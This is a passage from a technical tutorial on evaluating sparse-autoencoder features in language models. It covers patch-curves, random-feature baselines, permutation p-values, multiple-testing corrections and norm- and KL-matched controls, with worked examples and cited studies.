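| Left out of the full swap | B, C, A, E, D | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Averaged gradient | A, B, C, E, D | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

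An experimenter who looked only at K = 3 could report an effect of −1, 2 or 5 from the same five features.

Leaving features out one at a time has the opposite weakness. If B and C were backups for each other, so that either alone added the 3, removing one from the full swap would change nothing, and both would score 0. Chen and colleagues find the same pattern in gradient-based circuit search, where gradients from one run miss every AND connection and gradients from the other miss every OR connection.

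It is less clear how well gradients rank real features. Marks and colleagues found gradient estimates accurate for SAE features outside the earliest layers. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that, for connections between a model's components, the estimates were only weakly related to measured effects (R² = 0.27) and about twice as large.

Agreement between two ranking rules is also weak evidence that either is right. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared rankings of 116 SAE features in GPT-2 small on film reviews. Three attribution methods had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, but only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of each feature's measured effect on the logit difference between "wonderful" and "awful". Their correlations with the direction of that effect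 were close to zero. Part of the mismatch may arise because the methods explained the output of a separate sentiment classifier trained on the features, not the model's own logits.

Good estimates for single features can't replace the runs at each K either. Li added up estimates for individual features to predict how ablating several at once would change the next layer's code. The median error rose from 29 per cent of the true change with 2 features to 46 per cent with 16. Zhang and colleagues, who correct gradient estimates using a few real patches, also warn that accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee an accurate result when the components change together.

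### Ranking and scoring on different inputs

Any ranking rule that uses the outcome needs separate pairs for ranking and scoring. Suppose 1,000 features have no real effect, but chance variation in a small set of pairs gives their measured average effects a standard deviation of 0.1. The ten highest would then average about 0.27, and together they would appear to move the logit difference by more than 2.5. The curve would be steep when scored on the same pairs but flat on new ones. Choosing between ranking rules by comparing their curves also uses the outcome, so the experimenter must choose before the final test.

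Difference in strength avoids this problem and can be recomputed for each scored pair. But the top ten features may then differ between pairs, so the curve doesn't support a claim about ten particular features. To make such a claim, the experimenter has to fix one order in advance and use it for every pair.

### Reading the shape

An early jump followed by a plateau suggests that a few features are enough to produce most of the effect, but the remaining features may still matter. When the experimenter ranks the five features by their individual effects, the curve stays at 2 from K = 1 to K = 3. B is added during this plateau without changing the curve, and C then raises it to 5. A backup feature can also leave the curve flat because the feature it duplicates has already been swapped. When K doubles at each step, a feature that adds 1 and another that subtracts 1 may enter together and cancel.

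One check is to swap only the features that the plateau leaves out. At K = 2 in the same order, the set contains A and E. Swapping B, C and D instead gives an effect of 3 − 1 = 2, the same as swapping A and E. This resembles the test in which Marks and colleagues ablated a circuit's features.

The first features swapped can matter even if the curve starts flat. Under the strength ranking, the curve is still at 0 after E and B, yet B belongs to the pair with the largest effect. Chen suggests that a flat curve may indicate redundancy or superposition, but the same shape would appear if the first features have an effect only once another feature is also swapped, or if the ranking puts inactive directions first.

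A late jump often means that the last feature added completed a combination. In the strength ranking, C appears to add 3 at the final step, but it would add nothing without B. The height of a step depends on both the feature added and the features already in the set.

Many small, independent contributions would produce a steadily rising curve. Averaging curves that jump suddenly can produce the same shape. If the effect appears all at once on every pair, but at K = 1 on some pairs and at K = 2, 3 or 4 on others, the average rises gradually. Plotting a sample of the individual curves distinguishes the two cases.

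If the curve rises and then falls, the later features push the output away from the donor's answer, as D does. Where the fall occurs depends on how the features are ranked. Ranking by signed effect puts opposing features last, while ranking by absolute effect would put D second in the example and produce an early dip.

The shape of the curve also depends on the score. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) ablates features at layer 9 of GPT-2 that respond to particular names in the two-name task. Ablating one feature lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average when its name was the right answer and had almost no effect otherwise. Ablating fifteen together still left the model correct on 98 per cent of prompts, which the paper attributes to redundant pathways. Redundancy may exist, but it isn't needed to explain this result. Only about one of the fifteen features matters on any one prompt,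 and a loss of 0.67 rarely changes the answer when the logit difference averages about 3.5. An accuracy curve would look flat here even if every feature contributed independently.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Researchers drew similar curves for image classifiers before anyone trained SAEs on language models. Several methods produce a heatmap that shows how much each part of an image matters to the classifier, and people can easily prefer the heatmap that looks most sensible to them. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, tested heatmaps by destroying the image in the order they gave. They replaced the most relevant square of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, then the next, up to 100 squares, or 15.7 per cent of the image. After each step they recorded f, the classifier's score for its original answer. They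 summarised the curve as

area = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [f(original) − f(after k steps)], for k = 0 to L

averaged over 5,040 images. A good heatmap makes the score fall quickly, which gives a large area.

Their baseline was the same procedure with the squares in random order, repeated ten times to reduce the effect of chance. Heatmaps based on the classifier's gradients did worse than random order on one set of photographs. With the same classifier, they did better on another set, at least over the early steps. Samek and colleagues suggest that the photographs in the first set were too unlike the classifier's training data for its gradients to be informative.

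Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, called this a deletion curve and paired it with an insertion curve, which starts from a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first. A small area under the probability curve is good for deletion, and a large area is good for insertion. They warn that the replacement can itself provide evidence. For example, the classifier may classify an oval region revealed on a plain grey background as a balloon.

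A patch-curve combines deletion and insertion, since each swap removes information about the recipient and inserts information about the donor. The logit of the recipient's answer gives something like a deletion curve, and the logit of the donor's answer gives something like an insertion curve. The donor also supplies the replacement values, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose between blur, grey and random colours. Circuit studies use a related plot. For example, Arora and colleagues keep the K nodes with the highest attribution scores and evaluate the circuit at several values of K.

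### Random-K and the area between the curves

For a patch-curve, the equivalent of Samek and colleagues' reference is the Random-K curve. The experimenter shuffles the features, swaps the first 1, 2, 4 and so on in that order, and repeats this with many shuffles. In the five-feature example, the average over all 120 possible orders is:

| K | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-K average | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 4 |

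The Random-K and Top-K curves meet at both ends because both start with no features swapped and end with the same features swapped. This holds only if both draw from the same pool of features. The choice of pool also strongly affects how demanding the comparison is.

The plot should show the spread of the random curves as well as their mean. At K = 2, ranking features by their effects when swapped alone selects A and E. Swapping both has an effect of 2, nearly three times the random average of 0.7. But the ten possible pairs have effects from −1 to 3, and four of them reach 2 or more, so an effect of 2 is unremarkable at this K.

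Each random order should apply to the same prompt pairs as the ranking it is compared with. If one ranking is used for all pairs, drawing a new random order for each pair would average out much of the variation between orders and make the random band too narrow.

The area between the curves reduces the comparison to one number:

area = 1/(N + 1) · Σ [Top(K) − Random(K)], for K = 0 to N

In the example, this area is −0.83 for the ranking by difference in strength, 1.0 for the ranking by swapping each feature alone, 1.33 for the ranking by leaving each feature out of the full swap, and 1.5 for the ranking by averaged gradients. The experimenter can compute the same area for each random order and count how many match or exceed the ranking's. A ranking no better than random would beat all of 99 random orders only one time in 100, but it would beat all of five random orders one time in six.

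In this test, the random sets must be nested, so each random order keeps the features it has already swapped as K grows. Drawing a new set at every K gives the same average curve, but chance errors at different values of K tend to cancel. The areas under the random curves would therefore usually vary too little, which could make an ordinary ranking look exceptional.

The area also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. If K doubles at each step from 1 to 1,024, the last step covers half of a linear axis but only a tenth of a logarithmic one. A linear axis therefore gives most of the weight to large sets, although claims about features usually concern small ones. An area near zero can also hide curves that cross, with Top-K ahead at small K and behind at large K. Reporting the curves with the area avoids both problems.

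As with the image heatmaps, a ranking of SAE features can do worse than a random choice. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) compares selected features with random active ones on multiple-choice questions. The selected features changed the model's answer margin more than the random ones at two kinds of token position (0.187 versus 0.146 on average), but less at a third (0.154 versus 0.237). The 95 per cent bootstrap intervals for both differences exclude zero.

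## Comparing against randomly chosen features

Suppose swapping 20 selected features moves the logit difference by 1.0. The model may depend on these features for its answer, or swapping any 20 features may move the output about this far. A random-feature baseline tests the second explanation by repeating the swap with many random sets of 20 features, using the same prompt pairs and tokens. If the random sets often match the selected set's effect, the effect doesn't depend on having chosen these features.

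### What to draw from

The draws have to come from some pool of features, and the choice of pool determines what the comparison tests:

| Pool | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| The whole dictionary | Do the selected features have more effect than arbitrary entries, nearly all of them inactive? |
| Features active in either run | Do they have more effect than other features present on these inputs? |
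| Features whose strength differs between the runs | Do they have more effect than other differences between donor and recipient? |
| Features matched on firing frequency and strength | Do they have more effect than features that fire about as often and as strongly? |

The same result can look remarkable or ordinary depending on the pool from which the random features are drawn. Suppose the dictionary has 10,240 features, of which 50 are active in at least one of the two runs. Effects are additive, swapping all 50 moves the logit difference by 2.0, and swapping a selected set of 20 moves it by 1.0. Random draws of 20 from the whole dictionary have an average effect of 2.0 × 20/10,240, or about 0.004, so the selected set's effect is 256 times as large. Draws of 20 from the 50 active features average 0.8, which reduces the ratio to 1.25. If 10 of the 50 are equally strong in both runs, swapping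 them has no effect, and draws of 20 from the other 40 average 1.0, the same as the selected set.

When patching swaps feature values between two runs, the natural pool to draw random features from is those whose values differ between the runs, because swapping any other feature changes nothing. Ablation has no donor run, so the equivalent pool is the features active on the input being tested.

Many papers match the random features to the selected ones only in number. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), for example, compares its ablated sets with random sets of the same size. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) ablates one random feature in each of the eight layers that contain its selected features, in the image-and-text model PaliGemma 2. It ablates by projection, which can change the activation even where the feature is inactive, but a single draw per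 layer doesn't show how much the effect varies from one random feature to another.

Random directions in activation space can also serve as a baseline, but usually a weak one, because activations vary much more along some directions than others and a random direction mostly misses the important ones. None of these baselines tests the dictionary itself, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with some parts frozen at random values match fully trained ones on standard metrics.

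### Why the whole dictionary is a weak baseline

If N features include A active ones, a draw of K features contains K × A/N active features on average. The chance that it contains none is

P(none) = C(N − A, K) / C(N, K) ≈ (1 − A/N)ᴷ

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K features from N, and the approximation holds when K is much smaller than N. With 10,240 features and 50 active ones:

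| Features drawn | Average number active | Draws with none active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 99.5% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 91% |
| 256 | 1.25 | 28% |
| 1,024 | 5.0 | 0.5% |

At K = 20, about nine draws in ten replace zeros with zeros and so give the same output as the no-swap control. The random baseline therefore mostly repeats that control. Larger dictionaries make the problem worse. With 131,072 features and 50 active ones, more than 99 per cent of draws of 20 contain no active feature. Swapping features at several tokens helps somewhat, because a feature that is inactive at one token may be active at another.

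This baseline can make a negligible effect look significant. Any selected set that moves the output even slightly towards the donor's answer beats the 91 per cent of draws that leave the output unchanged. If the remaining draws push the output in either direction equally often, the selected set beats about half of those too. It then ranks in the top 5 per cent merely because some of its features are active.

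Patch-curves have the same problem. If the Random-K curve draws from the whole dictionary, its first 50 features include an average of 0.24 active ones. A Top-K curve that puts the 50 active features first, even in random order, has swapped all of them by that point. The gap between the curves would show that the ranking separates active features from inactive ones, but the experimenter could have identified the active features from the codes without patching.

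Restricting the pool to active features doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose each prompt pair has 50 active features, but 1,500 different features are active on at least one pair in the dataset. If the experimenter draws 20 of the 1,500 and uses the same 20 for every pair, on average only 0.67 of them will be active on each pair. A selected set of features that are active on most pairs would have an advantage just from being active more often. The experimenter can draw a new set for each pair, but this tests a selection rule instead of a fixed set. To test a fixed set, it is better to match each selected feature with controls that are active on about as many of the test prompts.

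### Matching on frequency and strength

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues matched whole sets of features this way in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026). Across four tasks and three types of SAE, they looked for features in Gemma-2-2B that were active at the final token on at least 90 per cent of a task's examples. In one task, the prompt pairs trigger words with made-up labels, and the model must give the label for a new list of words. They zeroed all the selected features together, keeping the error term, and counted correct answers on examples the intact model had answered correctly. For comparison, they zeroed 20 random sets of the same size, made up of features with similar firing frequency and average strength.

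In the labelling task, zeroing the nine selected features of a TopK SAE lowered accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent. Zeroing the random sets left it at 93.6 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. The selected sets lowered accuracy more than the average random set in all 12 combinations, but the difference varied. In a copying task with a ReLU SAE, accuracy fell by 4.3 points with the selected set and 1.7 points with the random sets, a ratio of 2.5. The highest ratios were about 15.

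Hoang and colleagues' random feature sets lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 7.9 points on average, so many of the features in them must have been active. An experimenter whose random controls have almost no effect should check whether the features in them were active at all.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) matches individual features instead of sets. The researchers trained SAEs at four sites in two small Pythia models and labelled each feature with the next token that was most over-represented when it fired. They tested whether removing a feature harmed predictions of its label token more than other predictions. Each feature had three controls from the same SAE with similar firing rates and strengths but different labels. Of the 405 features they could test, 45 per cent passed, compared with 0.5 per cent of the controls.

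The labels of strongly associated features are therefore much better than chance, though more than half of the features still failed. However, the controls were at a disadvantage, because a control that fires as often as the selected feature but before different tokens may be inactive where the experimenters measure the effect. So the comparison doesn't fully separate features that matter for a token from features that merely fire before it.

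A low pass rate may also mean that the test misses real effects. To check this, the experimenters built directions from the gradient of a token's logit, which should affect the prediction of that token. In the two Pythia-160M SAEs, 90 per cent of these directions passed the test, compared with 40 per cent of the selected features and none of the matched controls. In Pythia-410M, removing the gradient directions often had the wrong effect, so the test's sensitivity in that model is unknown.

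Close matching also leaves fewer features to test. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compares one quarter of an SAE's features, grouped by a score called dominance, with features from the other three quarters. Before matching, the groups' average firing frequencies differed by 0.715 standard deviations. Requiring matched features to be within five percentile points of each other in firing frequency reduced this difference to 0.034, but only 55.2 per cent of the features had a match. A limit of 20 points kept 86.2 per cent and left a difference of 0.165. The accuracy gap under study was between 2.0 and 2.5 percentage points at every limit, so the choice of limit made little difference here. When estimates vary with the limit, the unmatched features may behave differently from the matched ones, and the strictest limit does not necessarily give the best estimate.

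### Whether to exclude the selected features

Experimenters often remove the selected features from the pool before drawing random sets. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) does this with a small pool of candidate features, and also makes the random ablations similar in size to the real one. This exclusion seems sensible, since the random sets may otherwise contain some of the features under test. If 20 features are selected from a pool of 50, a random set of 20 drawn from the full pool would include 8 of them on average.

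Excluding the selected features from the random draws can produce false positives when the selected set is a large part of the pool. Suppose only one feature in a pool of 50 has any effect. A selected set of 20 that was chosen blindly will contain that feature 40 per cent of the time. When it does, random sets drawn from the other 30 features have no effect, so the selected set beats all of them. If the experimenter draws from all 50 instead, about 40 per cent of the random sets also contain the effective feature, and the selected set's result correctly looks ordinary. The difference between the two methods is negligible when the selected set is a tiny part of the pool.

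### From draws to a p-value

A histogram of the draws with a line for the selected set shows most of what matters. The selected set's percentile is the share of draws with a smaller effect. The p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + n)

where n is the number of draws and b is the number with an effect at least as large as the selected set's. For example, if 12 of 999 draws do at least as well, p = 13/1,000 = 0.013. The 1s count the selected set as one more draw. If it really is no different from the others, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. Without the 1s, beating every draw would give a p-value of zero, which no finite number of draws can justify.

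The number of draws limits how small the p-value can be:

| Draws | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.048 |
| 99 | 0.01 |
| 999 | 0.001 |

Using few draws also makes the p-value imprecise. With 99 draws, a set whose true p-value is 0.05 will typically get an estimate between 0.03 and 0.07. Adding draws only requires more patched runs, and the experimenter can stop early if many of the first draws beat the selected set.

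Hoang and colleagues report extremely small p-values for the selected sets, but these come from comparing the ablated model with the intact one. The p-values for the random sets appear to come from the same kind of comparison. None of them shows how unusual a selected set is among random sets. A p-value from ranking a selected set against 20 random sets would show this, but it can't fall below 0.048. That limit applies even to the accuracy of 18.4 per cent, which is almost 19 standard deviations below the random average of 93.6.

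### Ratios to a typical draw

A p-value doesn't show how large the advantage is, so the experimenter should also divide the selected set's effect by that of a typical random draw. The median draw is usually a better denominator than the mean, because a few features may have very large effects. In the ten models studied in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, about 1 per cent of SAE features jointly reconstruct one dominant direction of the activations. These features accounted for 2 to 66 times as much of the total ablation effect as would be proportional to their number. With only three random sets, a single such feature in one of them can dominate the mean.

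These features can also make up nearly all of the active features at a token. At tokens with unusually large activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in the SAEs for three of the models had directions at least partly aligned with the dominant one. A random sample of active features from such a token would consist almost entirely of these aligned features, so the baseline would differ from one measured at ordinary tokens.

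The ratio is unreliable when the median is close to zero. If most draws contain no active features, the median is exactly zero and the ratio is undefined. It is safer to report the selected effect, the median and the spread of the draws in the original units, with the ratio beside them.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* shows how much a random baseline can change the conclusion. The model is a small network that forecasts implied volatility (the size of future price movements implied by option prices) for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. It isn't a language model, but its inputs have known financial meanings, so the experimenters could specify in advance which concepts to look for. The usual tests, based on correlations and on patching without a random baseline, found five families of concepts that recurred across training runs: moneyness (how far an option's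 agreed price is from the current price), the current price level, interest rates, and the earlier skew and curvature of volatility across options.

The experimenters compared the effect of patching single features with that of patching random ones. The effect for moneyness was 4.49 times its random baseline (p < 0.001), but the average effects of the other families were no larger than those of random features. Probes could still predict several of these other concepts from the SAE's code, including skew and curvature, with R² between 0.27 and 0.49 on new data. The code contains information about these concepts, but patching gives no evidence that the network depends on their features more than on random ones.

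The experimenters also patched pairs of features to look for interactions. The interaction between moneyness and earlier skew was larger than those of most of 300 random pairs (p = 0.030). This is weaker evidence than the result for moneyness alone. Five families form ten pairs, and if they had tested all ten, p = 0.030 would not be significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

### Testing many features

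If an experimenter tests 1,000 features that have no special effect, about 50 will have p-values below 0.05. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 208 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.00024, and a p-value computed from random draws can be that low only if each test uses at least 4,159 draws.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni's, and much less strict when many of the features have real effects. The experimenter sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, and counts the first i results as significant. Under standard conditions, this keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant results at or below 5 per cent.

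When a search picks the single best feature, the experimenter can compare it with the best features from many searches where there is no real effect to find, rather than with one random feature. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses this method for differences in average feature strength between two groups of prompts. The largest difference was 31.55. The experimenters then shuffled the group labels 200 times and recorded the largest difference over all features each time. These averaged 1.43, and none reached 31.55, so the p-value is 1/201, just under 0.005. Similarly, if a set of features selected for patching was the best of several candidates, the experimenter can compare it with the best of several random sets. Scoring the selected set on new prompt pairs also removes much of the bias from picking the best candidate.

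### Pooling over many features with few draws each

Comparing each of 100 selected features with five randomly chosen controls can give strong evidence about the group, even though five controls can't give a p-value below 0.17 for any single feature. If the selected features are no different from their controls, each has a one in six chance of having a larger effect than all five of its controls. About 17 of the 100 should then do so, with a standard deviation of about 3.7 if the features are independent. If 40 do, chance is a very poor explanation.

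In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared features that respond to a single word and its variants with randomly chosen features from the same SAE. They zeroed each single-word feature where it was active and measured the change in that word's logit. Each had five random controls, although the reported counts for one of the seven combinations of model and SAE imply three. The controls' average strength when active was between half and twice that of the tested feature. They measured the controls' effects at the same positions and on the same word.

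For each layer, a rank test compared all the single-token features with all the controls to see whether the single-token features lowered the logit more. The difference was significant in 178 of the 208 layers after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across them. If there were no real effects, about ten layers would be expected to have uncorrected p-values below 0.05. In Llama-3.1-8B, only the last layer was not significant. It had just one single-token feature available, so the test could not pool results across features.

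Significant results in so many layers don't imply large effects. For one set of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the median single-token feature lowered its word's logit by 0.0024, and the median control lowered it by 0.00006. The feature's effect is 40 times larger, but it lowers the word's odds against another word by only about 0.24%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median feature lowered the logit by 0.37, which is large enough to matter.

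The controls' effects may be tiny because some controls were inactive at the tested word. Cho and colleagues matched controls on how strongly they fire when active, which doesn't ensure that they are active at that word. An inactive control has an effect of exactly zero. In two of the seven combinations, the median control effect was zero to five decimal places, as expected if at least half of the controls were inactive.

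Cho and colleagues also used a second, more demanding baseline. They had selected the single-token features because their decoder directions resembled the word's embedding, and removing any such direction might lower the word's logit. They therefore compared each feature with the five others whose similarity to the embedding was closest to its own. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, removing single-token features lowered the logit by 1.908 on average, and removing these controls lowered it by 1.318, or 69 per cent as much. The difference was still significant in eight of nine tests. But the controls were poorly matched. In Llama-3.1-8B, a control's similarity to the embedding typically differed from the feature's by 0.51, on a scale where a similarity of 1 is a perfect match. Better-matched controls might have had larger effects.

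The five controls for one feature are not independent, since they share the same word and positions, so counting them separately when pooling can make the evidence look stronger than it is. In the comparison with similar directions, Cho and colleagues also reduced each feature to one number, its effect minus the median of its five controls, and the same eight tests remained significant. Pooled results describe the group, so supporting a claim about one feature still requires many draws for that feature.

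### Self-correction in Llama-3.3-70B

Pooling isn't possible with a single set of features. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, tested one set of 26 features in Llama-3.3-70B. They asked the model practical questions, such as how to calculate a probability, while strengthening an unrelated feature to push its answer off topic. The model occasionally interrupted itself with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and started again. The self-correction rate is the share of all answers in which the model restarted in this way and its last attempt scored higher than its first.

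To find features involved in this behaviour, McKenzie and colleagues compared answers paired with their own questions and answers paired with the wrong ones. They then zeroed the resulting 26 features during the steered answers. For the baseline, they zeroed three random sets of 26 features with similar firing frequency and strength, using the same prompts and random seeds:

| Condition | Answers | Answers with a restart | Self-correction rate |
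|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing zeroed | 4,877 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 selected features zeroed | 4,875 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Matched random features zeroed | 14,450 | 7.9% | 4.2% |

First attempts were similar in quality in all three conditions, so the selected ablation didn't reduce self-correction by improving the first answers. Zeroing random sets of 26 similarly active features didn't lower the self-correction rate, which suggests that the reduction depends on which features are zeroed.

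The evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of answers, because the comparison uses only three random sets. If we treat every answer as independent, the difference between 2.8 and 4.2 per cent is nearly five standard errors. This shows that the selected set differs from these three random sets taken together, but not how much random sets differ from each other. If some other random sets would also lower the rate to 2.8 per cent, three draws could easily miss them. With three draws, the smallest possible p-value is 0.25, however many answers the model generates for each set. Generating about 700 answers for each of 20 random sets would have taken roughly as much compute and given a much better estimate of that spread, although each set's rate would have been noisier.

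McKenzie and colleagues repeated the ablation on 20 new questions because they had used the original ones to find the features. The rate fell from 5.0 to 3.8 per cent, but each condition had fewer than 240 answers, so the difference is only about three answers.

The matching may also have favoured the selected features. McKenzie and colleagues measured firing frequency and strength on answers generated without steering, but ablated the features during steering. In answers where the model later corrected itself, the selected features were 4.4 times as strong during the off-topic part as in answers without self-correction. Random features with similar strength in unsteered answers may not strengthen in the same way. Zeroing them would then have changed the activations less at the tokens that mattered most.

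## Making patches comparable in size and position

In the self-correction experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, the random features fired about as often and as strongly as the selected ones on ordinary answers, but zeroing the random features may still have changed the activations less than zeroing the selected ones. Any comparison between sets of features can have this problem, because one set may change the output more only because it changes the activation more.

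Suppose a selected set and a random set each contain 20 features with orthogonal directions of length 1. A swap changes the strength of each selected feature by 5 and each random feature by 1. If every feature adds 0.1 to the logit difference per unit of strength, the selected set has an effect of 10 and the random set an effect of 2. But the selected patch is also five times as long, so its features have no more effect per unit of change than the random ones.

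Matching features by strength doesn't guarantee patches of equal size, because feature directions aren't always at right angles. If two features each change by 3, the patch has a length of 4.2 when their directions are at right angles, 5.4 when their cosine similarity is 0.6, and 2.7 when it is −0.6. The experimenter therefore has to measure the length of the decoded patch.

### Five strength controls

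As in version A of the feature swap, the patch that a set of features S adds at token t is vₜ = D_S (z_donor,t − z_recipient,t)_S.

The total length, or norm, of a patch that covers several tokens is ‖v‖ = √(Σ ‖vₜ‖²). To compare v with a reference patch r, the experimenter can choose among five strength controls:

| Control | Rule | What it equalises |
|---|---|---|
| Total norm | Multiply v by ‖r‖ / ‖v‖ | The length of the whole patch |
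| Positionwise norm | Multiply each vₜ by ‖rₜ‖ / ‖vₜ‖ | The length at every token |
| Effect per unit norm | Divide each patch's effect by its own norm | Nothing in the runs; it rescales the results |
| Full-output KL | Multiply v by the α that makes D(P_recipient ‖ P_patched) the same as for r | The overall change in the next-token distribution |
| Answer-excluded KL | The same, after deleting the two answers from both distributions and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 | The change in the rest of the distribution |

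KL divergence here measures how far a patch moves the output from the unpatched recipient's, not how close it comes to the donor's.

Total-norm matching and positionwise matching differ only when a patch covers more than one token. Suppose the reference patch has norms 3 and 4 at two tokens, for a total norm of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the other patch has norms 8 and 6, for a total norm of 10. Total-norm matching halves the second patch to 4 and 3, so the larger change is still at the first token, while in the reference patch it is at the second. Positionwise matching rescales each token separately, which gives 3 and 4. Neither control changes the direction of the patch at any token.

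Dividing each effect by the norm of its patch needs no extra runs, but the comparison is fair only if the effect grows in proportion to the patch. The logit difference roughly does so when patches are small, but KL divergence is lowest when the output is unchanged and therefore grows with the square of a small patch. Doubling such a patch quadruples the KL divergence and doubles the KL divergence per unit norm, so the larger patch still looks stronger.

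### How output matching can hide an effect

Matching on KL divergence allows for the fact that the model responds more to some directions than to others. But the answers are part of the output, so the control partly equalises the effect that the experimenter wants to measure. Zhang and colleagues separate the two parts with an exact formula. If p is the recipient's total probability for the two answers, then

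KL = KL_total + p · KL_answers + (1 − p) · KL_rest

KL_total measures the change in the total probability of the two answers. KL_answers measures the change in how the model divides that probability between them, and depends only on their logit difference before and after the patch. KL_rest measures the change in how the model divides the remaining probability among all other tokens.

In the extreme case, the two answers have all the probability, so only KL_answers is left. Suppose that, at equal norm, a selected patch moves the logit difference towards the donor's answer by 2 and a random patch moves it by 0.5. To match the KL divergence, the experimenter would have to shrink the selected patch until it also moved the logit difference by 0.5, which would remove the fourfold difference however special the selected features were.

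Leaving out the answers avoids this circularity but has two problems. When the answers are "is" and "are", the rest of the vocabulary still contains "was" and "were", which carry much of the same information. A very selective patch is also hard to match. If it changed only the logits of the two answers, KL_rest would be zero at every scale, and no α could make it equal to the reference's.

A third option is to match the KL divergence on unrelated prompts. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) does this for steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations to encourage a behaviour. The vectors raised the target behaviour by an average of 0.124 on new data. Random directions matched on either norm or this KL divergence had an average effect close to zero, as did vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels. KL matching succeeded in 94.7 per cent of attempts. The method suits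 a steering vector because the same vector is used for every prompt. A donor swap produces a different patch for each pair of prompts, and adding that patch to an unrelated prompt may mean little.

### Different codes for the same features

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the choice of control matters by comparing two patches that should be nearly the same. Both swap the same group of features between the same two prompts. The reference patch uses the feature strengths that the SAE's encoder assigns, while the alternative uses strengths refitted to reduce the reconstruction error. The researchers scaled the alternative to match the reference and measured the absolute difference between the two patches' effects on the logit difference.

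They ran five such comparisons in Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Four used subject-verb agreement, with a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, and one used "himself" and "herself". KL matching left a smaller average gap than total-norm matching in all five. They then repeated one of the Llama comparisons on 304 new inputs, having fixed the sentences and the main analysis in advance. The reference patch here is the 12-feature swap described earlier, which switched the answer on 175 of them:

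| Control | Average gap (logits) | Answer switches | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.213 | 181 | 3 | 9 |
| Total norm | 0.181 | 165 | 11 | 1 |
| Positionwise norm | 0.134 | 167 | 10 | 2 |
| Full-output KL | 0.021 | 175 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer-excluded KL | 0.029 | 173 | 2 | 0 |

Total-norm matching barely reduced the average gap and lost 11 of the 175 answer switches, more than leaving the patches unscaled did. The refitted patches apparently needed some of their extra length to have the same effect. KL matching reproduced every decision. Zhang and colleagues measured the answer-excluded version only after seeing the other results, but it shows that the improvement doesn't come only from matching the two answers directly.

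The gaps are small compared with the median effect of the reference patch, which was between 3.3 and 4.6 logits in the earlier comparisons. A gap of 0.2 changes the answer only when the two verbs are nearly tied. In one example, which the researchers picked after seeing the results, "is" led "are" by 4.923 logits before patching. The reference patch put "are" ahead by 0.233. With total-norm matching, the refitted patch left "is" ahead by 0.034, which counts as a lost switch even though the two effects differ by only about 5 per cent.

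The ranking was different for the comparison of "himself" and "herself", which used Gemma-2-2B and prompts naming a male or female worker, such as "The male [occupation] beside the [object] could admire". On the 24 inputs where all three controls worked, the average gap was 0.012 with positionwise norm matching, 0.047 with KL matching and 0.085 with total-norm matching. Positionwise matching probably gave the smallest gap because the refitted patches already had an average cosine similarity of about 0.998 to the reference patches and differed mainly in how their norm was distributed across tokens. Correcting the norm at each token therefore almost recreated the reference patch. Positionwise matching failed on 18 of the 42 eligible inputs, so these averages come from a small and possibly unusual subset.

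In this comparison, answer-excluded matching increased the average gap from 0.089 to 0.139, even though it met its target on all 40 inputs. The patches became more alike in their effect on the rest of the vocabulary but less alike in how they divided probability between "himself" and "herself".

Patches with equal norms can have different effects. For Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues constructed codes that reconstructed the activations as well as the encoder's did. The resulting patches had the same length as the reference at every token but pointed as far from it as possible. Their median cosine similarity to the reference was 0.83. On the 478 inputs where KL matching succeeded, these patches had an average gap of 0.752 before matching and led to a different answer than the reference 77 times. KL matching reduced the gap to 0.028 and the number of different answers to 8. It failed on another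 26 inputs, where the average gap before matching was much larger (1.975), so the matched results exclude the hardest cases.

This success depends on choosing α separately for each input, after seeing its output. Zhang and colleagues also chose a single α, 1.25, on separate sentences and applied it to 346 new inputs. The average gap fell only from 0.876 to 0.704, compared with 0.046 when each input had its own α, and the gap grew on 216 of the inputs. They therefore call KL matching a diagnostic of how much disagreement remains between two patches, and caution that agreement with the encoder's patch doesn't show that either patch captures the model's mechanism.

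They also asked a different question from the one a random baseline is used to answer. They wanted to know whether two versions of one patch are equivalent, so a control that removes the difference between them is useful. When an experimenter compares selected features with random ones, the difference is the finding, and such a control may remove it.

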